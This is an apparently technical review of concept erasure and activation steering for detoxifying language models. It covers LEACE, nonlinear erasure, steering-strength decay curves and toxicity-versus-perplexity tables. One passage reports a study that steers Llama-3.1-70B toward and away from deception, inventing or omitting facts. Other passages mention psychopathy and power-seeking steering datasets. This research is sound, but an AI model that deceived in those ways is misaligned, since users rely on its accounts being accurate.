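A concept can also be detectable within each topic even when the overall averages show no difference. Suppose toxic posts about politics score +1 along a direction and harmless ones score −1, while the signs are reversed for posts about sport. With equal numbers of each, toxic and harmless posts have the same average score, and a linear probe can't distinguish them. If the topic is encoded elsewhere in the activation, a nonlinear probe can identify toxic posts perfectly by combining the topic with the score. To prevent this, an edit would have to equalise the averages for toxic and harmless posts within each topic as well as overall.

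Shi and colleagues give a related example in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a nonlinear decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover both features too.

### The cost of correlation

A concept can have a direction entirely to itself and still be costly to erase, if it tends to occur together with something useful. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, x = (c, u), where c is toxicity and u is informality. They lie on separate axes at right angles. Let c be +1 for toxic text and −1 for harmless text, equally often, and let u have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.6 with c. Then we can write

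u = 0.6c + 0.8e

where e is the part of informality that has nothing to do with toxicity. It has variance one and is uncorrelated with c. Anything uncorrelated with c can track u only through the 0.8e term, so it can account for at most 0.8² = 64% of u's variance. No linear edit can do better while removing all correlation with c. In general, an edit can keep at most 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation. That is 91% for a correlation of 0.3, but only 19% for 0.9.

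Some edits do more damage than they need to. The average toxic activation is (1, 0.6) and the average harmless one is (−1, −0.6), so the difference in means points along (1, 0.6). That vector has a squared length of 1.36. Plain projection removes everything along it, and the average squared change is the variance in that direction:

(1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6²) / 1.36 = 2.08 / 1.36 ≈ 1.53

LEACE instead replaces each number with the closest value that is uncorrelated with c. It sets c to 0, a mean squared change of 1, and changes u to u − 0.6c = 0.8e, a mean squared change of 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 1.36.

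| Edit | Activation afterwards | Squared error | Can a linear probe still find c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set only c to zero | (0, u) | 1.00 | Yes, through u |
| LEACE | (0, 0.8e) | 1.36 | No |
| Project out the difference in means | (−0.35e, 0.59e) | 1.53 | No |
| Two rounds of nullspace projection | (0, 0) | 2.00 | No |

Nullspace projection does worst here. A least-squares classifier predicts c from the first number alone, so the first round removes that number. The next classifier predicts c from the trace of it in u, so the second round removes u entirely.

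LEACE and plain projection both preserve e, and a new classifier trained on either result could recover it equally well. But a steered language model isn't retrained, so its later layers still read informality from the second number. That number keeps 64% of its usual variance after LEACE, but only about 35% after plain projection. Plain projection also leaves some of e where the later layers read toxicity.

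Setting only c to zero fails as erasure, but it may be the best edit for detoxification. It leaves informality unchanged and prevents later layers from reading toxicity directly. A probe could still use informality to predict that the text was more likely to be toxic, but that matters only if the model does the same. To find the c axis, researchers would need toxic and harmless examples that are equally informal, so that their averages differ only in c. With ordinary data, the averages would differ by (1, 0.6), which includes a difference in informality.

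*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) argues against erasing the concept of toxicity, because a model that cannot tell toxic text from harmless text may be unable to avoid writing it, and might even write more. The paper instead proposes moving toxic states to where the harmless ones are. It proves that the smallest linear edit of the toxic states that makes the two averages equal is to shift them by the difference in means. This is a justification for ordinary steering vectors, but it assumes that the program can identify the toxic states and shifts only those.

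### Erasing more than the linear trace

Nonlinear methods try to make an activation statistically independent of the concept, so that no probe could predict the concept better than chance. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method, Obliviator, that does this gradually. It trains a series of small networks, each of which reduces dependence on the concept, including nonlinear dependence, while trying to preserve other information. After each step, the researchers measure how well nonlinear probes can predict the concept and how well another classifier can do a useful task, which shows how much task performance is lost as the concept is erased.

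In the main comparisons on BERT, the erased concept could still be predicted with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, while Obliviator reduced that accuracy to chance. Accuracy on the useful task fell less when Obliviator could use that task's labels during erasure, and the loss also depended on the model. Results for GPT-2 and BERT were similar, but with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and profession labels, erasing gender only slightly reduced accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects dependencies a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the world.

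How well a concept can be separated also depends on the data. In an experiment on tweets, the researchers used a sample in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, then tried to remove dialect. The more lopsided they made the sample, the more information about sentiment they lost. Someone who collects toxic examples from one community and harmless ones from another could create the same problem.

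Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, ask when it is possible to remove a concept and nothing else. They assume that each activation x is a function of the concept c and a variable s that stands for everything else, and that different pairs (s, c) give different activations. An encoder turns x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and c. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between z and c.

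Their theorem says that if c and s are independent, z is independent of c, and the decoder rebuilds x perfectly, then z contains all the information in s and none about c. The proof rests on an identity for any code that is computed from x and independent of c:

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

The left side is the information that z carries about x. The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains given both z and c. Perfect reconstruction makes that term zero, so no other code independent of c can carry more information about x. The theorem describes a code that meets these conditions, but training may not produce one.

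The researchers compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies, again removing gender and checking how well a classifier could still predict the 28 professions. Always guessing the more common gender in this dataset is right 53.7% of the time. Obliviator's figures are for comparable gender accuracy.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
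|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Profession accuracy on BERT was 80.5% before erasure, so the new method lost about 6 points where Obliviator lost about 20 or more. Most of Obliviator's loss therefore came from the method, and removing gender may itself require a loss of less than 6 points. The result for Llama is weaker because a probe still beat chance by about 9 points, so erasure was incomplete. Erasure was also incomplete on the tweets. The researchers detected no dependence between code and dialect with 1,000 samples, but with 5,000 they detected it in at least half of their subsamples.

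Predicting a profession is also much easier than writing text. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's activations with reconstructions during generation, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructions that left the concept unchanged did similar damage, so the cause was imperfect reconstruction. For their detoxification results, they instead kept the original activations and added only the change that the decoder associates with the concept.

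### Is toxicity independent of everything else?

The condition that c and s are independent is the hardest one for toxicity to meet. Simai and colleagues grouped prompts from RealToxicityPrompts into 20 topics by the similarity of their sentence embeddings. A prompt's topic alone predicted whether it was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe with access to the model's full activations reached 86.8%, so topic alone accounts for more than half of the probe's improvement over guessing. An edit that keeps these 20 topics readable from the activations cannot reduce the best probe's accuracy below 71.4%.

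This figure probably overstates the link between topic and toxicity in ordinary text. The researchers left out prompts with intermediate toxicity scores, which makes the two classes easier to tell apart. The algorithm that formed the topics may also have grouped some prompts because they were insulting. But some link surely exists, since people are ruder about politics than about gardening.

Dialect is correlated with toxicity in the labels partly because classifiers overrate the toxicity of African American English. A vector built from such labels will partly point toward the dialect, and erasing everything correlated with them would remove some of the dialect along with the abuse. Better labels would reduce this problem but not the similar one with emotion, because insults really are often angry. Choosing different examples can still help, as it did when Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues used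 ordinary non-toxic comments instead of loving text.

Toxicity therefore fails the strict condition, but the damage may be limited. Simai and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three useful numbers, only one of which depended on the concept. Even when they strengthened that dependence, a probe could not recover the concept from the code. The other two numbers remained almost perfectly readable, while the dependent one gradually became less so. If real activations behave the same way, removing toxicity would also remove some information about topic and anger but leave grammar intact.

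The two-number example also fits the theorem. If e is fully independent of c, the code can be e, and the decoder can rebuild informality perfectly from e and the toxicity label. But the code alone accounts for only 64% of the variance in informality. "Everything else" in the theorem therefore means only what remains after removing everything that toxicity predicts, and a writer may want to keep some of what is removed.

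### One direction, four effects

Changing a steering vector's strength can change the kind of effect it has as well as the size, although we have assumed so far that a direction means the same thing at every strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports an experiment that produced a single steering vector for four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the vector steers a language model toward one task and not the other three.

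Adding two steering vectors does not always combine their effects. Hewitt found two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task. Adding a vector against toxicity to one against flattery may therefore not produce a polite and candid model.

A network could do this with units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, which many networks use. If we write such a unit as r(), the combination r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3) is positive when the strength α is between 1 and 3 and zero otherwise, so three units are enough to detect a band of strengths. A unit can also have a threshold that two vectors reach together but neither reaches alone.

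One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by optimisation, raising the probability of the desired responses while penalising other changes to the model's predictions. With enough freedom, such a search may find odd directions that ordinary text would never reveal. A difference in means is at least computed from activations the model produced while processing real text.

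Hewitt replies that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors steer and preserve quality better. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition rules out these counterexamples. Hewitt acknowledges that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear.

The reply assigns the burden of proof correctly, but the experiments don't show how often an ordinary toxicity vector would behave like this, because Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties and nobody builds a detoxification vector that way. The objection is most convincing at low strengths, where a difference in means moves an activation between regions that real text reaches. It is much less convincing at high strengths, because any vector, including a difference in means, can push the model into states that no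 text produces.

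## Why does stronger steering damage fluency?

Stronger steering damages fluency partly because it can outweigh the context when the model chooses a word. Suppose the vector is added just before the model scores its candidate words, so that it raises or lowers each word's score by a fixed amount. If a word that fits the sentence scores 5 higher than one that doesn't, it is about 150 times as likely. Now suppose steering at strength α raises the ill-fitting word's score by α relative to the other. The two words are equally likely at α = 5, and the ill-fitting word is about 150 times as likely at α = 10. The context still contributes only 5 points however large α gets, so with enough strength the model repeatedly writes the word that the vector favours most.

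*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that as steering gets stronger, the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target concept start to fall while those of the concept's own tokens are still rising. The paper treats this as useful because it keeps steering focused on its target. But most of a sentence consists of words like "the" and "of", which belong to no particular concept, so the grammar will suffer if their probabilities fall far enough.

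Steering usually adds a vector many layers before the output, and the layers in between can amplify or distort its effect. Explaining the loss of fluency therefore requires knowing which internal states those layers can handle.

### Preference and utility

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate two effects of steering. Preference is the model's tendency to express a concept, whether or not the text is well formed. Utility is its ability to write a coherent, relevant answer in the requested format, regardless of preference. A positive restaurant review and a negative one differ in preference but can have equal utility. Their example of low utility is "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", which is positive about the restaurant but useless as a review.

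To measure the two, they take a prompt with a matched pair of completions and compute the probability that the model gives to each. For detoxification, the pair could be a polite reply and an abusive one. They assume that each probability is a product:

P(polite) = U × p

P(abusive) = U × (1 − p)

Here U is the probability that the model does the task properly, and p is the probability that it leans toward politeness. Dividing the first line by the second cancels U:

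preference = log[P(polite) / P(abusive)] = log[p / (1 − p)]

Adding the two lines cancels p instead, because p and 1 − p sum to 1. This gives U = P(polite) + P(abusive), and therefore:

utility = log[U / (1 − U)]

Both quantities are log-odds, meaning the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. A value of zero means even odds. Some invented probabilities show how the measures behave:

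| | P(polite) | P(abusive) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.10 | −3.18 |
| After harmless steering | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.10 | −3.18 |
| After damaging steering | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.10 | −5.52 |

The model's preference between the two replies is the same in the last two rows, but in the last row the model is ten times less likely to give either reply.

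### The decay curve

At low strengths, preference rises in a nearly straight line. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) explains this with Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds of a concept are the sum of a prior term and a term for the evidence in the prompt. The paper proposes that each unit of steering strength adds a fixed amount to the prior term. If the log-odds start at −4 and each unit adds 2, the probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%, so a small change in strength can change the output substantially. Across five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas, such as a psychopathic one, the paper's predictions for strengths not used in the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

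A straight line cannot explain damage, though, and answering "Yes" or "No" hardly tests fluency. Xu and colleagues add the idea of an activation manifold, a region with relatively few dimensions where the activations from ordinary text lie. Training has fitted the later layers to states in or near this region. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the region, and the later layers then process the state less reliably. The researchers describe the loss with a decay function of the strength m:

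D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−k)

D equals 1 at m₀, the strength at which the line crosses the region. L sets how far the activation can move before the decay becomes serious, and k sets how steeply D falls after that. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two fitted curves are:

preference = (am + b)D(m) + c

utility = dD(m) + e

The number a measures how closely the steering vector lines up with the model's preference direction. Utility has no matching term in m because Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector is at right angles to the utility direction. In their account, steering reduces utility only by moving the activation out of the ordinary region.

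For an invented example, let D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/4), preference = mD(m) and utility = 4D(m).

| Strength m | D(m) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Raising the steering strength m from 0 to 1 increases preference by 0.8 and reduces utility by 0.8. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases preference by only 0.2 and reduces utility by 1.2. Past m = 2, more steering reduces both. A strength of 4 gives the same preference as a strength of 1 with a quarter of the utility, so a strength of 1 is better, but toxicity scores alone would not show this difference.

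Whether preference eventually falls depends on k. At high strengths, mD(m) behaves like m^(1−2k), which falls toward zero when k is above one half, as in the example, and levels off when k is exactly one half. Xu and colleagues found that preference typically rose linearly with strength, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, then declined and also flattened. Even if preference never falls, there is no reason to increase the strength past the bend.

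### How much the good fits prove

Xu and colleagues tested the curves on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using three datasets that covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. None was about toxicity, and the researchers acknowledge that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored. The curves had much the same shape whether they varied the strength of difference-in-means vectors, trained vectors or two kinds of change to the model's weights, which suggests that the damage is not unique to steering vectors. The fitted curves explained most of the variation, with R² mostly above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit) and always between 0.95 and 0.99 for difference-in-means.

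These impressive numbers don't show that a concept can be separated from fluency. U cancels for any pair of completions, because any two positive numbers that sum to less than 1 can be written as U × p and U × (1 − p), where U is their sum. It would cancel even for a concept thoroughly entangled with grammar. We assume independence when we interpret U as competence and p as leaning, and the calculation doesn't test that interpretation. Suppose steering halves the model's competence at abusive replies, perhaps because they use more slang, but doesn't change its competence at polite ones. Measured preference then rises by log 2, or 0.69, although the leaning hasn't changed.

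The equations are also very flexible. The decay function has six adjustable parameters, three for each sign of m. Preference adds three more and utility adds two, with one fewer in each case if the two halves have to meet at zero. With that many parameters, the equations could fit many smooth curves that bend and flatten. Preference and utility each get their own decay function, so good fits don't show that both have the same cause. A harder test would estimate the decay from utility alone and use it to predict where preference bends.

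Xu and colleagues ran one harder test, in which they fitted the curves to training examples and applied them unchanged to new ones. With steering vectors, the utility curves usually transferred well, with R² of 0.96 or more in all but one case, where it was 0.37. The preference curves transferred less reliably. For Gemma's difference-in-means vector on psychopathy, R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Refitting the curve to the same new examples raised R² to 0.89, which shows how much the fit can depend on adjusting the curve's parameters to the data. A good fit is also weak evidence that a vector works well. On the original examples, that curve had an R² of 0.97, yet the vector raised accuracy on the psychopathy task only from 50% to 53%.

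The researchers measure utility on the reference completions, so a steered model that would write an equally good reply in different words gets a low score. Like perplexity on human-written text, this measure never requires the model to continue from its own output.

### Overlap with directions the model needs

A different explanation does not assume that steering is at right angles to utility. The vector may point partly along directions that the model uses for other things, so steering would change those things directly, even while the activation stays in its ordinary region. This would add a term in m to the equation for utility, like the one in the equation for preference.

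The two explanations predict different damage at low steering strengths. If m₀ is zero, the decay function starts flat and the loss grows with the square of m, so halving a low strength cuts the damage to a quarter, whereas with overlap the change is proportional to m and halving the strength halves it. Xu and colleagues sometimes saw utility rise slightly when they steered a little in one direction. They suggested that the unsteered activation was not quite at the best point of the ordinary region, but a small overlap would produce the same rise.

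In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured overlap directly. For each of a set of exam-style questions, they computed the direction in activation space that most quickly raises the right answer's score above a wrong one's, then averaged these directions. Overlap is the absolute cosine between this average and the steering vector, so 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. They also measured how far steering moved the activation at a later point in the model. The table below combines their figures for four vectors that steer refusal. The "classifier" vectors use the weights of a probe trained to tell the two kinds of example apart.

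| Vector and model | Overlap | Size of shift | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, Gemma-7B | 0.007 | 16.9 | +0.25 points |
| Difference-in-means, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.078 | 0.9 | +1.5 points |
| Classifier, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.020 | 54.7 | −6.0 points |
| Classifier, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.086 | 59.4 | −11.25 points |

Damage in this table follows the size of the shift much better than it follows overlap with capability. Ding and colleagues suggest that the classifier vector did more harm than the other Llama-2-7B-Chat vector because it overlapped more, but its overlap was only 10% larger, while its shift was 64 times as large. The classifier vector on the 13B model had about a quarter of the overlap of the harmless vector on the 7B model, yet performance still fell by six points. Activations differ in scale between models, so the shifts are only roughly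 comparable across rows.

The overlap score could still miss some harm because opposite effects cancel in the average. If half the questions need a push one way along some direction and the other half need the opposite push, the average is zero, and a vector along that direction would seem harmless while spoiling half the answers. The benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a drop in performance on them is only indirect evidence about fluent writing.

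### Random vectors as a control

If only the size of the push mattered, a random vector of the same length would do as much harm as a concept vector. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, ran this control on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct while steering toward and away from two kinds of deception, inventing facts and leaving them out. Luikham took normalised difference-in-means directions either from the last token of the prompt or from the tokens of the response, and applied them at layers 19 to 32. Without steering, perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text was 4.81. With steering in either direction, it was as follows:

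| Strength | Random vectors | Vectors from the prompt | Vectors from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.86–4.94 | 5.23–5.78 | 5.52–7.99 |
| 1.0 | 5.12–5.32 | 7.28–9.12 | 9.35–64.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.67–6.09 | 13.4–17.9 | 35.5–11,146 |

At the highest strength, random vectors raised perplexity by at most 27%, while concept vectors multiplied it by anywhere from nearly 3 to more than 2,000. Perplexity rises with steering strength in every column of the table, but the vector's direction determines how much it rises at a given strength.

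Some of this gap may come from steering at fourteen layers at once. Concept directions at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so their pushes add up. Random directions drawn separately for each layer would partly cancel, leaving a total push up to 3.7 times smaller (the square root of 14). But this doesn't easily explain why perplexity ranged from 13 to 11,146 across concept vectors at strength 1.5.

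Random vectors damage fluency only mildly because they barely overlap with any particular direction that the later layers use. Each activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, so the cosine between a random direction and any such direction is typically only 0.011. A concept vector mainly changes the activation along directions in which real texts differ from one another, and the later layers are likely to be sensitive to those differences.

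The random-vector control is hard to explain with the simplest version of the manifold account. If ordinary activations around any given point vary in only 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, about 99% of a random push's length points out of the region they occupy, and no push of the same length could take the activation much further away. If distance from the region caused the damage, random vectors should be among the most damaging. The account can explain the control only if it gives more weight to movement that the later layers respond to, which makes it much more like the overlap explanation.

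Luikham's results also show that a steering vector can damage fluency without suppressing the behaviour it targets. An LLM judge rated the omission of facts in unsteered answers at 49.7 out of 100 on average. A vector taken from the prompt, at strength 1.0, lowered this to 14.0 with a perplexity of 8.5. A vector taken from the response to suppress the same behaviour, at the same strength, left omission at 55.2 and damaged fluency far more, with a perplexity of 64.5. Random vectors turned an average of 35% of invented answers into honest ones, compared with 86% and 97% for the two prompt-derived vectors against invention. Some of a steering vector's apparent effect may therefore be one that any disturbance would produce.

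Perplexity on Wikipedia text was a poor guide to the coherence of the generated answers. One vector raised it to 13.9, almost three times the normal value, while the judge gave the answers full marks for coherence. At a perplexity of 11,146, the judge's average score on one set of prompts was still 76 out of 100. That score is probably too high, because on responses that the judge had marked below 90, a human rater gave an average of 24 and the judge gave 50.

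### Straight lines through curved regions

The damage may also depend on the shape of the region that ordinary activations occupy. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop, with the days in order. They then moved the activation from one day to another, in a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through the averages.

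Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in between, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". On some straight paths, unrelated words together became more probable than any single answer. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre. This explains the results, because near the centre all seven days are almost equally far away and the activation no longer indicates any particular one.

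The researchers measured how unnatural each path was by adding up the distance between the model's output probabilities along the path and those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios, and the average improvement was 2.8-fold. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the output pass naturally from one answer to the next. The search used no information about the shape of the activations, but the paths it found followed the curve better than straight lines did.

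This helps reconcile the manifold account with Luikham's results with random vectors. The centre of the circle lies in the same plane as the days, and later layers must read that plane to answer the question. A random push hardly moves the activation within that plane. The harmful states may be unusual combinations of values in the dimensions the model reads, and movement in the other dimensions may matter much less.

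Nobody knows whether toxicity has a curve of this kind. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts with an obvious order, scored only the next token, and left abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy for later work. Their straight paths also ended at a state the model produces naturally. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it may not end at such a state and could well do more damage than their straight paths did.

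### Why the same vector breaks some texts and not others

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) starts from the fact that concept directions overlap. For each input, it defines an axis from the current activation to the activation of a fluent text that expresses the target concept. Several concepts usually change between these two activations, and the components of those changes perpendicular to the axis cancel. For example, if the target concept contributes (3, 2) and everything else contributes (1, −2), the total is (4, 0), which lies along the axis. Adding more of the target concept alone would push the activation sideways, because no other concept would cancel its perpendicular component.

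A steering vector averaged over many examples rarely matches the axis of any one input. Gao and colleagues split the vector into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and summarise the perpendicular part in a plane. They divide this plane into ranges of directions called sectors, some of which make the concept appear sooner while others delay it. The hypothesis is named after this arrangement of an axis with a plane around it, divided by angle.

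Researchers tested this hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradually shrinking the part of each steering vector perpendicular to the axis while varying the steering strength. When they kept more of the perpendicular part, both the concept and the breakdown in the text appeared at lower strengths. The output was most stable when they removed that part completely. This fits the hypothesis, but removing the perpendicular part also shortens the vector. For example, a vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the axis loses 40% of its length. A shorter vector would need a higher strength setting to produce either the concept or the breakdown. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would separate the two explanations.

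Gao and colleagues also argue that the axis and the steering vector alone are not enough to identify the helpful sectors. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, and the same sideways push may help with one mixture and hinder with another. In their data, inputs with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared (correlation −0.034). This is weaker evidence than the proof, since noisy measurements would also give a correlation near zero. Other information, such as the wording of the prompt, might still predict the outcome. Their most detailed maps of the sectors come from optimised vectors, and Hewitt's counterexamples are a reason to distrust those vectors.

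If inputs do differ this much, a smooth average curve can hide abrupt failures. Suppose ten prompts each produce perfect text up to some strength and nonsense beyond it, with breaking points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. As strength increases, the share of good texts falls steadily, reaching half at 5.5, although no single text gets gradually worse. The decay function of Xu and colleagues is an average over inputs, so it fits this case as well as one in which every text declines together.

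## How much toxicity can one fixed vector remove, and at what cost?

A fixed vector can remove about half of a model's toxicity with a small rise in perplexity, but removing most of the rest raises perplexity far more. The clearest recent figures come from an October 2026 comparison by Simai and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They took 1,000 prompts from a pool of RealToxicityPrompts with equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts. The model wrote 20 tokens after each prompt, always choosing the most probable token, and the classifier Detoxify scored the text for toxicity. Each method changed the activation at every step, whatever the model was writing.

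One method was activation addition (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues), which adds the same vector each time. Topicality in the table is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the prompt and the continuation.

| Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |

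At strength 1, the vector removes 53% of the toxicity and raises perplexity by 17%. At strength 2, it removes 82% and raises perplexity by 92%. The vector keeps working as the strength goes up, and each of the last two half-steps removes 38% of the remaining toxicity. But there is less toxicity left to remove, and each half-step raises perplexity more than the one before. Going from 1.5 to 2 lowers toxicity by only 0.018 and adds 1.62 to perplexity, nearly three times the increase from 0 to 1.

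Where the vector is added helps explain this pattern. Simai and colleagues edit the activation after the last layer, just before the model scores the candidate words. A fixed vector there adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each word's score, so it works as the "soft" blacklist that Han, Xu and colleagues described. The steered model chooses a different word only where these changes outweigh the gap in score between the top candidates. Doubling the vector's strength roughly doubles both the number of places where this happens and the average loss of log-probability at each one, so the total loss should roughly quadruple.

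The measured perplexities are close to what we would expect if the logarithm of perplexity rose with the square of the strength. Extrapolating from the result at strength 1 gives 4.91 at strength 1.5 and 6.48 at strength 2, and the measured values are 4.98 and 6.60. No later layer has to process an unusual state here, so Xu, Wu and colleagues' explanation for lost utility can't directly account for this rise.

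These results may not hold for vectors added at earlier layers. Simai and colleagues chose the final layer because attention in later layers draws on unedited tokens, which partly undoes an earlier edit. In the revised results of Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, activation addition on a Llama 3 model removed 20% of the toxicity but raised perplexity by 28%. That is a much worse tradeoff, although the models and the scoring differ.

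### Do more elaborate methods do better?

Mean matching, the shift from the toxic average to the harmless one that Singh and colleagues justified, is also a fixed vector if the program adds it everywhere. At strength 1.5, it removed 42% of the toxicity in the Qwen experiment and raised perplexity by 9%, to 3.74. Simai and colleagues don't explain how their activation-addition vector differs from this one, but the two may differ in little more than length. Interpolation from the table above suggests that activation addition at a strength of about 0.7 would remove the same 42% and raise perplexity by about 8%.

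Mean-and-covariance matching, also from Singh and colleagues, makes the spread of the toxic activations match that of the harmless ones as well:

h' = W(h − μ_toxic) + μ_harmless

The two μ terms are the class averages, and the matrix W gives the toxic activations the covariance of the harmless ones. In one dimension, W is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose toxic activations average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A toxic activation of 10 then moves to 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 6, whereas mean matching would move it to 8. If both sets of activations were normally distributed, this map would turn the toxic distribution into the harmless one while moving the activations as little as possible.

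Simai and colleagues' nonlinear method uses the autoencoder from their work on erasure. It decodes each activation twice, once with the label "toxic" and once with "non-toxic", and adds the difference to the original activation, so the size and direction of the shift can vary from token to token.

Simai and colleagues compared the methods at strengths that gave similar topicality. Each cell below gives toxicity, then perplexity.

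| Topicality | Activation addition | Mean-and-covariance matching | Nonlinear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.35 | 0.076, 4.03 | 0.078, 3.94 | 0.074, 3.81 |
| About 0.30 | 0.047, 4.98 | 0.034, 5.28 | 0.037, 4.77 |
| About 0.26 | 0.029, 6.60 | 0.018, 7.66 | 0.018, 6.86 |

The nonlinear method does best overall, but not by much. At a topicality of about 0.30, it removes 77% of the toxicity, compared with 71% for activation addition, and its perplexity is 4% lower. In the last row, it leaves less toxicity than activation addition but has a slightly higher perplexity. All three methods at least roughly double perplexity by the time toxicity falls below 0.03, so the steep rise in perplexity from removing the last of the toxicity is not limited to fixed vectors.

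The differences in the top row are too small to mean anything. With 1,000 prompts, a gap of 0.002 in average toxicity could come from two continuations switching from clearly harmless to clearly toxic. Simai and colleagues also found that moving the unsteered model to another type of GPU changed 232 of the 1,000 continuations, because tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks highest, so they ran every row of the comparison on one GPU. Activation addition also differs slightly in the top row, with a topicality of 0.335 rather than 0.35.

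### What perplexity and topicality miss

Simai and colleagues computed perplexity with the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B. The unsteered text is made up entirely of that model's own top choices, so almost any other text will get a worse score, even if it is better. If the model's top choice is an insult, for example, a polite replacement will have a lower probability. Some of the rise in perplexity may therefore come from removing toxicity rather than from a loss of fluency. A perplexity of 6.60 also isn't alarming in itself, since it means that the model gives a typical token a probability of about 15%, down from 29% without steering.

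Topicality, like other similarity scores, can penalise detoxified text when the prompt is abusive, and it also rewards copying the prompt. When given a headline mocking "Million Moron Marches" in Washington, the unsteered model more or less repeated it, including the insults. With the nonlinear method at strength 2, the model wrote that the two largest marches "both involved people marching". This is clean, grammatical and on topic, but it says almost nothing, which would not show in either score. This example is one of a handful that Simai and colleagues selected to show the method working, so typical outputs may be worse.

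Twenty tokens are also too few to show much repetition, and nobody rated the continuations for fluency, so we can't tell from the table how many of the steered texts were both non-toxic and fluent.

### Harmless text pays the same price

An older experiment in *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the rise in perplexity from steering is not much smaller on harmless prompts. It should be much smaller if perplexity rose mainly because steering replaced insults, since harmless prompts lead to fewer insults. The method adds a fixed vector to the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It scales each vector by how accurately a probe at that head can tell toxic from harmless text, but the scaling is the same for every prompt and token.

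They sampled 25 continuations per prompt, averaged the worst toxicity scores, and computed perplexity with a slightly larger model from the same family.

| Model | Toxicity removed | Rise in perplexity, toxic prompts | Rise in perplexity, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 64% | 39% | 39% |
| MPT-7B | 42% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 65% | 64% |
| OPT-6.7B | 30% | 113% | 100% |

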